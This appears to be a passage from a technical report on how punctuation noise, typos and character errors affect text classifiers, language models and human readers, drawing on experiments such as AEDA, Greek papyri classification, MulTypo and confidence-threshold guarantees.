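The film-review sentence has eight words, so it would get one or two extra marks, for example "A warm, clever ; film with a ? superb score." In long sentences, the rule adds about one mark for every six words on average. Karimi and colleagues set the upper limit because they suspected too much noise would do harm, but they did not test higher rates.

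They used five datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Training texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 7,791 |
| CR | Whether a product review is positive or negative | 4,067 |
| SUBJ | Whether a sentence is subjective or objective | 9,000 |
| TREC | Which of six kinds of question it is | 5,452 |
| PC | Whether a comment lists a pro or a con | 40,000 |

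The main experiment used two fairly small neural networks, a recurrent one, which reads a sentence word by word, and a convolutional one, which looks for short patterns of words. For every original sentence, the researchers added 16 altered copies to the training set. They then measured clean accuracy, averaging over the five datasets and five training runs:

| Network and training text | 500 examples | 2,000 | 5,000 | Full set |
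|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, original text only | 73.5 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| Recurrent, with EDA | 76.1 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| Recurrent, with AEDA | 77.8 | 83.9 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| Convolutional, original text only | 76.5 | 83.8 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Convolutional, with EDA | 77.5 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Convolutional, with AEDA | 78.5 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 88.1 |

AEDA beat EDA at every dataset size. Averaged over the two networks, it gained 3.2 points over the original text with 500 examples and 0.5 points with the full set, but the convolutional network lost half a point with 5,000 examples.

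The number of copies mattered most for small training sets. For the recurrent network, one altered copy of each sentence raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points. With more copies, the gain reached almost 4 points on the smallest training set but was only about 1 point on the full set.

Karimi and colleagues attribute AEDA's advantage over EDA to AEDA losing no information. Deleting or replacing words can remove the evidence for the label, and 16 damaged copies repeat the damage. This explanation is plausible, but EDA also did worse here than in its original tests, which they suspect is because the texts were divided differently into training and test sets. *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (2022) found that EDA could help or harm models that decide whether two texts match, depending on how much original training data the models had. The gap between EDA and AEDA may therefore vary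 between tasks.

It's also unclear how much of AEDA's gain comes from the punctuation. Sixteen extra copies give the network 17 times as much text in each pass through the data, and the experiment didn't compare them with 16 unaltered copies. *Does Incomplete Syntax Influence Korean Language Model?* (2024) later used plain duplicates as one of its baselines, alongside EDA and AEDA.

The evidence is weakest for pretrained models. With one altered copy of each training sentence, AEDA raised BERT's accuracy from 91.10% to 91.76% on SST-2 and from 97.0% to 97.2% on TREC. These gains are 12 more correct answers out of 1,821 and one more out of 500. Training from a different random starting point could easily produce differences of this size.

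### Punctuation noise at test time

Extra punctuation can do more harm when it appears only in the test text. *ArithmAttack* (Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, 2025), which Karimi also worked on, inserted the same six marks into maths problems for eight language models, with the number of marks set at 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 fell from 82% accuracy on clean text to 77% at the highest rate, and Gemma 2 fell from 50% to 36%. The words were all intact, so the loss can't come from missing words. A classifier might well lose less, because solving a maths problem takes several steps, any of which can go wrong.

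Removing punctuation has a smaller effect in a task closer to classification. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied language models used as judges of text in place of human readers. The judges read 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two employees lacked stamina, and classified each answer as favouring the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added noise to the answers and counted how often each judge changed its decision.

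One kind of noise combined the removal of punctuation marks with lowercasing, so its results don't show which of the two mattered more. Another consisted of typos. At the setting that Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real user text, a nominal rate of 30%, the judges changed these shares of their decisions:

| Judge | Punctuation and capitals removed | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% |
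| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% |

Some of this difference arises because, at the same nominal rate, typos altered 27% of the words and changes of case and punctuation altered only 16%. Per altered word, both kinds were about equally disruptive for Gemma and Qwen3, and only Llama was clearly more sensitive to typos. GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its decisions under every kind of noise. Some of those changes may be random variation between runs, because Ryu and colleagues ensured repeatable output only for the other three judges.

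The changes also went mostly in one direction. When punctuation and capitals were missing, the four judges together switched from "neither" to one of the two people 197 times, and the other way only 56 times. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to take in the whole answer to reach a neutral verdict, but may favour one person on the basis of a surviving fragment. They measured how stable the decisions were and did not check which were correct. Still, when changes go mostly one way, even a low overall rate of them can noticeably inflate the number of texts that get a particular label.

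### Harmful and useful noise

Changes of case and punctuation, which this report has so far treated as errors that don't affect the correct label, may be evidence for that label in sentiment, spam or abuse detection. *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing* (Al Sharou, Li and Specia, 2021) therefore distinguishes harmful noise, which obscures the meaning or worsens a program's performance, from useful noise, which serves a purpose and helps with the task. Whether a feature is harmful or useful can depend on the task.

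Al Sharou and colleagues tested the effects of lowercasing and removing punctuation on three collections of tweets, using a case-sensitive BERT. The tasks were to detect offensive language, identify informative tweets about COVID-19, and classify the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Lowercasing lowered macro-F1 for offensive language but raised it for the other two tasks. They explain that offensive tweets are more likely to contain words in capitals. Removing punctuation lowered the score on all three tasks, especially sentiment, partly because it deleted emoticons such as ":-)".

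BERT was trained and tested on texts with the same changes, so it could adapt to them. The losses therefore reflect lost information more than unfamiliar tokens. But the effects were small, at most a few per cent of the score. On the airline tweets, macro-F1 varied between training runs by about 3% of its value without any changes, so the smaller effects there could be due to chance.

Al Sharou and colleagues then removed only the features that had proved harmful for each task. This worked better than keeping every feature, while removing them all worked worse. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated because they chose what to remove using scores on the same test texts. Still, the opposite effects of lowercasing are a reason to test it on each task before making it a standard step.

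AEDA avoids the most obvious version of this problem by leaving the original punctuation in place. However, it adds exclamation and question marks at random to texts with every label, so a classifier may learn to give those marks less weight. The added marks can also change the meaning, as when a question mark turns "The battery lasts all day" from praise into doubt. AEDA still raised the recurrent network's accuracy on both the film and the product reviews that Karimi and colleagues used, so any such harm there was smaller than the benefit.

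## How accuracy falls as noise increases

Extra punctuation and capitals leave the letters of a word in place, but wrong, missing and extra letters change its spelling. As these spelling errors increase, they destroy more of the patterns that a classifier learned from clean text. Accuracy rarely falls in proportion to the noise. Some classifiers lose little accuracy until about a tenth of the characters are wrong and then get much worse, while others decline steadily from the start.

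### How many letter sequences survive

The formula for the chance that a whole word escapes noise also applies to shorter sequences of letters. If errors hit each letter independently with probability *c*, a sequence of *n* letters survives with probability

(1 − *c*)^*n*.

| Error rate per character | Three-letter sequences that survive | Five-letter sequences that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% |
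| 10% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |

Longer sequences are more informative, since five letters often identify a word, but noise is more likely to corrupt them. Repushko and Chepel saw this effect in a search program that they tuned on clean Greek texts. The tuning led to six-letter sequences, and searches of clean text were almost perfect. At 30% noise, the program's score fell to 0.29, while a program that ranked texts by edit distance scored 0.51.

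A classifier can lose many letter sequences and still classify a text correctly because most texts are redundant, and long texts are the most redundant. Repushko and Chepel point out that at 20% noise, a text of 500 letters still has about 250 intact three-letter sequences, five times as many as an error-free text of 50 letters.

A simple model shows roughly how much length helps. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each intact sequence, and each weight favours the correct label by *m* on average, with a standard deviation of *s*. With *N* intact sequences, the total favours the correct label by *Nm* on average, with a standard deviation of *s*√*N*. The ratio of the two, which determines how often the classifier is right, grows with √*N*. Halving the number of intact sequences lowers this ratio by 29%, whereas making the text ten times as long more than triples it. The model is too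 optimistic in ignoring broken sequences, which can happen to match sequences that count towards a wrong label.

### Four tasks on Greek papyri

Repushko and Chepel measured how accuracy changed on several tasks as noise rose from 1% to 50%. Most Greek papyri are unpublished, and the researchers wanted to know how accurately software must read the handwriting before the output is useful. They took 63,846 published texts and removed accents, capitals, punctuation and word spaces, so that only the letters preserved on the papyrus remained. They then added errors at 14 exact character error rates. On average, 60% of the errors were substitutions, 20% were insertions and 20% were deletions.

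Three of the four tasks involved classification: telling documents from literature, assigning a document to one of four types, and assigning it to one of 16 subtypes, such as receipts, petitions and private letters. The fourth was to estimate the year a document was written.

They trained four kinds of model, all on clean text only:

- a classifier that weights letter sequences of one to five letters;
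- fastText, which learns a vector for each sequence of three to five letters and averages them;
- a small character-reading network with 2.6 million parameters;
- the byte-reading network ByT5-small, with 218 million parameters, which was the only pretrained model and did not take part in the subtype task.

To compare the tasks, Repushko and Chepel calculated retention, the share of clean performance the models keep, at each error rate. For dating, where a lower error is better, they divided the error on clean text by the error on noisy text. They defined a task's threshold as the highest tested error rate at which retention is at least 90%. Retention must also be at least 90% at every lower rate, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must reach 90%.

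| Task | Best clean result | Threshold, average of models | Threshold, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary or literary | 0.898 macro-F1 | 20% | 20% |
| Document type | 0.909 macro-F1 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Document subtype | 0.845 macro-F1 | 5% | 10% |
| Date | 55 years' average error | 3% | 3% |

Documents and literary works differ in vocabulary throughout, so almost any surviving passage helps to tell them apart. The letter-sequence classifier still scored 0.852 on this task at 20% noise and 0.796 at 30%. A date is more likely to depend on a few words, such as a ruler's name, which would explain why noise reduces dating accuracy so much. Dating was also hard without noise, and the best model put only 68% of clean texts in the right century. Its accuracy fell to 49% at a 20% error rate and 34% at 30%, compared with 29% for always guessing the most common century.

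Classifiers can lose accuracy at different rates once noise passes a threshold. On document type, the letter-sequence classifier started at 0.909 and lost little up to 10% noise. It then fell to 0.678 at 20% and 0.163 at 30%, barely better than the 0.121 from always choosing the most common type. The character-reading network started lower, at 0.811, but still scored 0.466 at 30% and was the best model from 25% upwards. Repushko and Chepel explain that the letter-sequence classifier needs exact matches, which stop occurring, while the network responds more loosely to local context.

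This level stretch followed by a steep drop looks different from the steady exponential decay that Tao and colleagues found in sentence-similarity scores. But the drop is probably steeper than independent errors would cause, because Repushko and Chepel never put two errors on neighbouring letters, which spreads the damage more widely. If all the errors were substitutions, this rule would leave about 23% of three-letter sequences intact at a 30% error rate, instead of the 34% that the formula gives, and about 7% of five-letter sequences instead of 17%.

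### Long texts, short texts and missing lines

The results for different lengths fit the arithmetic. For the letter-sequence classifier, Repushko and Chepel compared texts under 100 letters with longer ones:

| Task | Length | Clean macro-F1 | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | Under 100 letters | 0.92 | 3% |
| Document type | 100 letters or more | 0.91 | 15% |
| Documentary or literary | Under 100 letters | 0.83 | 10% |
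| Documentary or literary | 100 letters or more | 0.92 | 25% |

The classifier identified document type equally well in short and long clean texts, but the short ones could tolerate only a fifth as much noise. Testing only on clean text would not have revealed this difference. Below 20 letters, however, its accuracy in telling documents from literature was close to chance even without errors.

Text length does not explain why some tasks tolerate more noise than others. The document-type task tolerated less noise than the task of telling documents from literature, even though its texts were longer, with a median of 410 letters compared with 122.

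Long texts can also do worse once the noise is heavy enough. At a 30% error rate, the classifier scored 0.071 on document type for texts of 1,000 to 1,999 letters, compared with 0.163 overall. Repushko and Chepel attribute this to the many broken sequences that accumulate in a long text.

Removing text did much less harm than garbling it. When Repushko and Chepel removed 30% of the lines and left the rest clean, the score on document type fell from 0.909 to 0.881, about the same drop as a 10% error rate caused. Removing a line loses the evidence in it, but leaves the other lines intact and adds no false evidence.

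### Scattered and clustered errors

A wrong letter breaks every sequence that contains it, so an isolated error breaks up to *n* sequences of length *n*. If *r* wrong letters are adjacent, these sequences overlap, so the total is at most *r* + *n* − 1 instead of *r* × *n*. For example, three scattered errors can break 15 five-letter sequences, while three in a row can break only 7.

Repushko and Chepel tested several arrangements with the same number of errors. At a 20% error rate, the letter-sequence classifier's scores on document type were:

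| Errors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scattered, substitutions only | 0.587 |
| Scattered, the usual mix | 0.678 |
| Scattered, with some lines worse than others | 0.691 |
| Scattered, equal parts substitutions, insertions and deletions | 0.735 |
| Substitutions grouped into runs of two to four letters | 0.828 |

The equal mix did less harm than substitutions alone, partly because an inserted letter leaves all the original letters in place. Grouping the errors made the largest difference, raising the classifier's threshold from 12.5% to 17.5% for identifying document type and from 20% to 30% for telling documents from literature.

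Errors made by real software also come in runs. To see how much this matters, Repushko and Chepel used Anagnostes, a handwriting recogniser that they had developed themselves, to transcribe 373 papyri it had never processed before. The median error rate was 22%. For each transcription, they made five artificial versions of the same text with the same number of scattered errors. The macro-F1 scores on document type, which they could test on 220 of the papyri, were:

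| Model | Clean text | Real errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sequences | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.501 |
| fastText | 0.797 | 0.714 | 0.434 |
| Character-reading network | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.580 |
| Byte-reading network | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.384 |

Three quarters of the real errors were next to another error. The real errors left 60% of the four-letter sequences intact, compared with 37% in the artificial versions, where the errors were scattered. On papyri with error rates between 20% and 50%, the letter-sequence classifier kept 93% of its score on clean text with real errors and 34% with scattered ones. Real errors also raised fastText's average dating error less, from 39 years to 66, compared with 101 for scattered errors.

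Thresholds from scattered noise are therefore probably too pessimistic for real transcriptions, but the evidence is weak at low error rates. Only 32 of the papyri in the document-type test had an error rate below 10%, the range that contains the average thresholds for document type, subtype and date. On those papyri, the letter-sequence classifier did not do reliably better on real errors than on scattered ones. The measured error rates also leave out lines that the recogniser missed or read too badly to match with the published text, a median of 11% of the lines on each papyrus.

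These thresholds cannot be assumed to hold for other kinds of text. The models were small, and larger pretrained ones might tolerate more noise or less. Standard formulas make Greek documents unusually redundant. The texts also had no word spaces, so the study could not cover errors that split or join words. The effects of length and clustering follow from simple arithmetic and should carry over more easily, at least to classifiers that rely on letter sequences.

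### MulTypo and current language models

Large language models may have an advantage over such classifiers, because their training text already contains many ordinary typing errors. Zhao and colleagues built their typo generator, MulTypo, to imitate these errors in 12 languages. It adds one typo at a time:

1. Choose a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. Numbers are off limits, whether in digits or in words.
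2. Choose a letter other than the first, with a preference for later ones.
3. Choose a replacement, deletion or swap (28.25% each) or an insertion (15.25%).
4. For a replacement or insertion, use the key immediately to the left or right. Swap two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands.
5. Halve the word's chance of being chosen again, and repeat until the text has the required number of typos.

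To check whether MulTypo's typos look human, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences each. Half came from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that used the same operations but did not take the keyboard layout into account. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic. Sentences looked less natural as the typo rate rose, so the highest rates are more a stress test than an imitation of everyday typing. People rated only how natural the typos looked, not whether they understood the text.

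Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the scores of one of them, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The rates are typos per hundred words:

| Task | 10 typos | 40 typos | 70 typos | 70 naive typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 56.2 |
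| General knowledge | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| Maths problems | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 12.0 |

At the highest rate, the naive typos reduced performance more than MulTypo's on every task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because similar ones appeared in their training data.

They also conclude, from the results of all the models, that natural language inference is relatively robust and that tasks requiring reasoning are fragile. But guessing among three labels gives about 33% on inference, so accuracy has less room to fall there. As typos rose from 10 to 70 per hundred words, Gemma lost 56% of its lead over guessing on inference, but only 29% on reading comprehension, where questions have four options. It lost 28% of its score on the maths problems, where guessing hardly helps. By this measure, inference was the most fragile of the three tasks.

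Larger models were not always more robust to typos. With 10 typos per hundred words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score, averaged over tasks and languages, and the largest lost 3.7%. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Neither instruction tuning nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made models more robust, though instruction tuning raised clean scores.

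Differences between models can be much larger than this on a plain classification task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested how well models sort requests to a digital assistant. Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 25.9 points for a reasoning model based on Qwen. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typos lowered it from 71.8% to about 60%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell only from 62.4% to about 61%. A developer choosing between these two by clean accuracy would have seen a nine-point gap that disappeared when requests contained typos. The test used only 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact figures are uncertain.

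Light noise often lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models French questions with fixed answers, including review ratings and natural language inference. They removed apostrophes or accents, or added keyboard typos. Two language models checked that the correct answer to every altered question had not changed, and human reviewers checked a sample. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy the most. At the higher noise level, which altered 10% of the words (5% for apostrophes), the models lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points of accuracy, and only two of the six losses were clearly larger than chance.

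Even the most capable models make more mistakes on noisy text, at least when they have to solve problems. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of two OpenAI models, neither of them the company's latest, on four sets of questions that include school maths and choosing the right continuation of a description. Keyboard noise lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 8 points and GPT-5.4's by 9, or by 15 when GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering. The paper attributes the larger drop to early misreadings, which a long chain of reasoning carries forward instead of correcting. Dillitzer and colleagues had concluded from changes of letter case that such reasoning protects models from noise, but these results are evidence against that.

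Classification seems to be easier for these models. When GPT-5.4 judged short answers in Ryu and colleagues' experiment, typos changed only 1.7% of its decisions. The two results are not directly comparable, since one measures changed decisions and the other measures lost accuracy, but the gap is large.

### When a small loss breaks a guarantee

Losing even one or two points of accuracy can matter a great deal when software uses a classifier's confidence to decide what to do. Such software often acts automatically on confident decisions and sends the rest to a person. The developer uses labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold at which, say, at least 95% of the automatic decisions are correct.

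Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested whether such a guarantee survives noise. He used two typed decision models, which are classifiers that take a text and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. One was Jev, a commercial model, and the other was Laya, which has public weights. Both had to choose the purpose of a request to a digital assistant from a short list. Brom repeatedly drew samples of clean requests, chose a threshold on each sample, and counted how often automatic decisions on other requests fell short of the promised 95%. The noisy requests combined typos in 10% of the words with swapped words, missing accents and missing punctuation:

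| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Guarantee broken, clean | Guarantee broken, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya with extra training, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya with extra training, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya as released, Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
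| Laya as released, English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

Jev's English result shows that a small loss of accuracy can break the guarantee. In a related test in which Brom chose the threshold on English requests, Jev made more than 99% of the decisions automatically, and 96.2% of them were correct, only 1.2 points above the guaranteed minimum. Noise lowered Jev's accuracy by 1.3 points, and the guarantee failed three times out of four.

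The average loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how often the guarantee fails. The released version of Laya lost 7 points in English, far more than Jev, but its guarantee failed much less often. Failure depends on how many new errors fall among the automatic decisions and how many more errors the threshold could allow before breaking the guarantee. On news headlines, typos changed Jev's accuracy by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, but its 95% guarantee still failed 20% of the time. Brom recommends choosing the threshold on text with the same kind of noise that the classifier will process in use.

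The French results of Yu and colleagues point the same way. They measured the quality of each model's probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The score got worse with noise for all six models. Larger models lost less accuracy within each family, but their probabilities did not always hold up better:

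| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.3 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.7 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.2 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.6 | 0.011 |

Yu and colleagues improved the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its predictions more or less confident. A constant fitted on clean questions also worked on noisy ones. This is compatible with Brom's results, because a correction can improve probabilities on average without keeping accuracy above a fixed level.

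Some methods are better than others at identifying which decisions are likely to be wrong. Ruan and colleagues compared pairs of decisions, one wrong and one correct, from a classifier of stress in social media posts, and measured how often the classifier was less certain about the wrong one. On clean text, this happened in 81% of pairs with their own method and in 41% to 58% with several standard methods, where 50% is chance. Their method remained better than the others as they added noise to up to 25% of the characters. Such a method helps to pick out doubtful cases for a person to check, but does not by itself guarantee any particular accuracy.

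### Random typos and chosen typos

All these figures describe random noise. Someone who wants to fool a classifier can choose the typos, and then far fewer are enough. Brom tried this on 200 Portuguese requests with a search program that repeatedly made whichever typo most lowered the probability of Laya's original decision. The share of decisions that changed was:

| Version of Laya | One typo | Two typos | Three typos |
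|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| With extra training | 27.5% | 59% | 77.5% |

The results in English were similar. By comparison, random typos in 10% of the words lowered the accuracy of the version with extra training by about 3 points in Portuguese. English requests in this dataset average about seven words, so that rate is less than one typo per request. Changed decisions and lost accuracy are roughly comparable here because almost all the original decisions were correct.

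A 30-letter request has well over a hundred possible typos, and an attacker needs only one that works. Still, for the version with extra training, nearly three quarters of the requests withstood the worst single typo that the search found. The average loss of 3 points from random single typos must therefore come mostly from the remaining quarter, which is much more vulnerable than the rest.

Laya's confidence does not show which requests these are. Among the decisions that the search changed, its median confidence in the original decision was 0.9999. For example, it classified "open temperature" as a question about the weather with 99.93% confidence, but classified "open temprature" as a request to play music.

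## Where noise destroys the meaning

Most people would still understand "open temprature" as a question about the weather, so the request kept its meaning despite the typo that made Laya label it as music. The typo exceeded Laya's *model limit*, the amount of noise at which a classifier trained on clean text stops being reliable. The *reader limit* is the amount at which a person can no longer assign the right label, and the *information limit* is the amount at which the text no longer contains enough evidence for anyone to do so.

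The thresholds that Repushko and Chepel found for papyri are model limits. Neither people nor models can go beyond the information limit, but both may fail well before it, and people don't always tolerate more noise than models. All three limits also depend on the label. A noisy review may still be recognisable as a film review even when nobody can tell whether the writer liked the film.

### What noise can and cannot remove

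The information limit follows from a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let *Y* be the label, *X* the clean text and *Z* the noisy text, and suppose that the program adding the noise never looks at the label. Then

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain terms, noise can reduce what a text reveals about its label, or leave it the same, but cannot increase it. Coulombe compared repeated alterations of a text to the telephone game, in which children whisper a sentence along a line. Each child can guess at the original sentence, but has no evidence about it beyond what the previous child whispered.

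The inequality applies to repair programs too, so a spelling corrector cannot restore evidence that the noise removed. It helps by supplying knowledge of the language. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon described the redundancy of English, the constraints that its statistical structure places on a text. For example, U nearly always follows Q, so a reader who sees "qiet" can fill in the missing letter.

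Noise can help a classifier only if the classifier uses the evidence imperfectly. Real classifiers do, and they sometimes perform better with less information, as they did when Al Sharou and colleagues lowercased tweets for two of their three tasks.

The information limit also depends on the kind of noise. If a program replaces, on average, 25 of every 26 letters with a random different letter, every letter of the alphabet becomes equally likely in every position. Only the word lengths, spaces and punctuation still reveal anything about the original. A program that shuffles the letters within each word keeps all the letters, so much of the evidence may survive even if hardly any word is spelt correctly.

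### Models that fail on readable text

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible control characters after every visible character of a maths problem, as a way to deter cheating in online exams. A student sees the normal problem, but anyone who copies it into a language model also copies the hidden characters. With three hidden characters after each visible one, the character error rate is 300%, but no information is lost, because a simple program could recover the original exactly by deleting them.

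Under this noise, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 95.6% to 2.2%, while DeepSeek-Reasoner's fell only from 94.4% to 70.6%. With one hidden character per visible one, and without reasoning at length first, the Qwen3 model solved 43% of the problems. It solved 66% when Zhuo and colleagues told it to remove the noise, and 79% when they showed it one worked example. The noise was the same kind and strength each time, so missing information can't explain the difference.

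If any reader or program can reliably recover the label, the text must contain enough information to identify it. A failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the reader or program may have been unable to use it. On heavily garbled papyri, for instance, the character-reading network did much better than the letter-sequence classifier.

Noise can also do the opposite, making text hard for people to read while a model receives it almost intact. *perturber* (2026), a service that produces altered text for testing language models, can add a hidden code that makes many programs display the text backwards. The letters stay in their normal order in memory, and a model reads them in that order.

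### Fading evidence and changed words

Noise usually weakens the evidence for a label gradually, as more words become hard to recognise. But a single edit can also change the label at once by turning one valid word into another, as when "The film is not dull" becomes "The film is now dull". The reader then sees no sign of an error.

The constructed example below includes both kinds of loss. The review has 50 letters and digits. Each row keeps the substitutions from the row above and adds more, leaving spaces and punctuation alone. The last three columns give what a reader would probably conclude:

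| Rate | Text | Topic | Verdict | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The film is not dull: 94 minutes, four actors, one scene, no music. | Film | Favourable | 94 minutes |
| 4% | Tke film is not dull: 94 minutes, four acvors, one scene, no music. | Film | Favourable | 94 minutes |
| 10% | Tke film is not dull: 91 minbtes, four acvors, one scege, no music. | Film | Favourable | 91 minutes (wrong) |
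| 20% | Tke film is now dull: 91 minbtea, foxr acvors, onp scege, no muhic. | Film | Unfavourable (wrong) | 91 minutes (wrong) |
| 40% | Tke folm zs jow duql: 21 hinbtea, foxr ycvord, onp bcege, no muhit. | Film, as a guess | Unclear | Unclear |
| 60% | Rke xolc zs jow puql: 21 hivbtka, fsxr ycvlrd, onp bcwge, no mrhit. | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The topic remains recognisable longest because five words indicate it: "film", "minutes", "actors", "scene" and "music". If each character has an independent 20% chance of error, there is an 84% chance that at least one of these words stays intact, compared with 64% for "94" and 51% for "not". The topic's real advantage is larger, because "acvors" and "muhic" are still recognisable. A longer review would probably express its verdict in several phrases, so the verdict would be lost more gradually, as the topic is here.

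Random noise rarely turns "not" into "now". If each letter has a 5% chance of being replaced by one of the other 25 letters at random, the chance of this change is 0.95² × 0.05/25, or 0.18%. In 10,000 reviews that each contain one decisive "not", about 1,430 would have some error in that word, but only about 18 would have "now". Noise that replaces letters with neighbouring keys would never turn "not" into "now", because W is not next to T, but it could produce "nor".

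Other words change into valid words more easily. *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which the share of random errors that produce a valid word reaches 13% with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 15% with 350,000. One of the paper's examples is "copying", which becomes "coping" when the "y" is dropped.

### Names and numbers

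Almost any change to a number produces another valid number. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017), by Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, a swap turns $10.74 into $1.074 in a customer's complaint about a charge. Readers can easily tell from the context that "no" in the same sentence should be "on", but they have little chance of restoring the amount. Names pose a similar problem. A reader can repair a famous name but can't know that an unfamiliar "Reid" used to be "Reed".

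Hemmer and colleagues estimated how much of this damage cannot be corrected. They simulated an idealised corrector that was given the exact frequency of each word in a collection of documents and the exact probability of each character error, but corrected each word without using the words around it. With random substitutions in 7% of the characters, it chose the wrong word 4.7% of the time on receipts, where a quarter of the words contain a digit, and 4.2% of the time on forms, where 14% do. Its error rates were lower on three collections that consisted mostly of ordinary words.

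Noise at that rate affects about 30% of five-letter words, so the corrector must have repaired most of the damage. With substitutions that imitated real scanning errors, its error rates rose to 8.4% on receipts and 7.1% on forms, mainly because scanning software confuses digits more often than letters. These figures approximate the limit of what can be recovered from single words. A reader who uses the rest of the text could do better, though context seldom reveals the price of an item on a receipt. But the corrector had access to the amounts that occurred in the collection, which no real reader has.

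Tests of language models also suggest that numerals matter. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports that the model LLaDA solved 76.5% of school maths problems when real misspellings replaced about 16% of the words and left every numeral intact. With swapped characters at a comparable rate, it solved only 37%. The paper attributes the gap to the intact numerals, although the misspellings may also have been more common in the model's training data than random swaps.

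### How people read altered text

Graham Rawlinson, a doctoral student at Nottingham University, ran some of the earliest experiments on scrambled words. For *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (1976), he tested adults and children on passages and single words. In one comparison, he kept the first two and last two letters of each word and either shuffled the middle letters or replaced them with x's. Both versions disturb the order of the letters, but only the x's remove them, so the comparison tests how much the right letters help readers even when they are in the wrong places.

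Rawlinson concluded that people identify the middle letters of a word largely regardless of their position. A reader can recognise a word from enough of its letters even when some are in the wrong place. Larger groups of letters seemed to matter only at the beginnings and ends of words.

A message that circulated on the internet in 2003 claimed that Cambridge researchers had found that letter order does not matter as long as the first and last letters of each word stay in place. No such research had taken place at Cambridge, and the claim is too strong. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, pointed out that "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery" follows the same rule and is much harder to read than the original. The original was easy to read partly because many of its letters had moved only a short distance.

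Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how small swaps of letters affect reading. Thirty students read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers swapped letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words. Swaps inside a word gave sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help." The students read 255 words per minute in normal text, 227 with inner letters swapped, 189 with swaps at the ends of words, and 163 with swaps at the beginnings. They answered comprehension questions accurately, but half reported a few words they did not understand.

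Substituted letters did far more harm in an experiment by Rayner and Kaiser from 1975, which Rayner and colleagues summarise. Some replacements looked like the original letters, as in "pncblem" for "problem", and others did not, as in "prkylem". Reading times, with normal text as 1, were:

| Part of the word | Letters swapped | Similar letters substituted | Dissimilar letters substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
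| Inside | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| End | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Beginning | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

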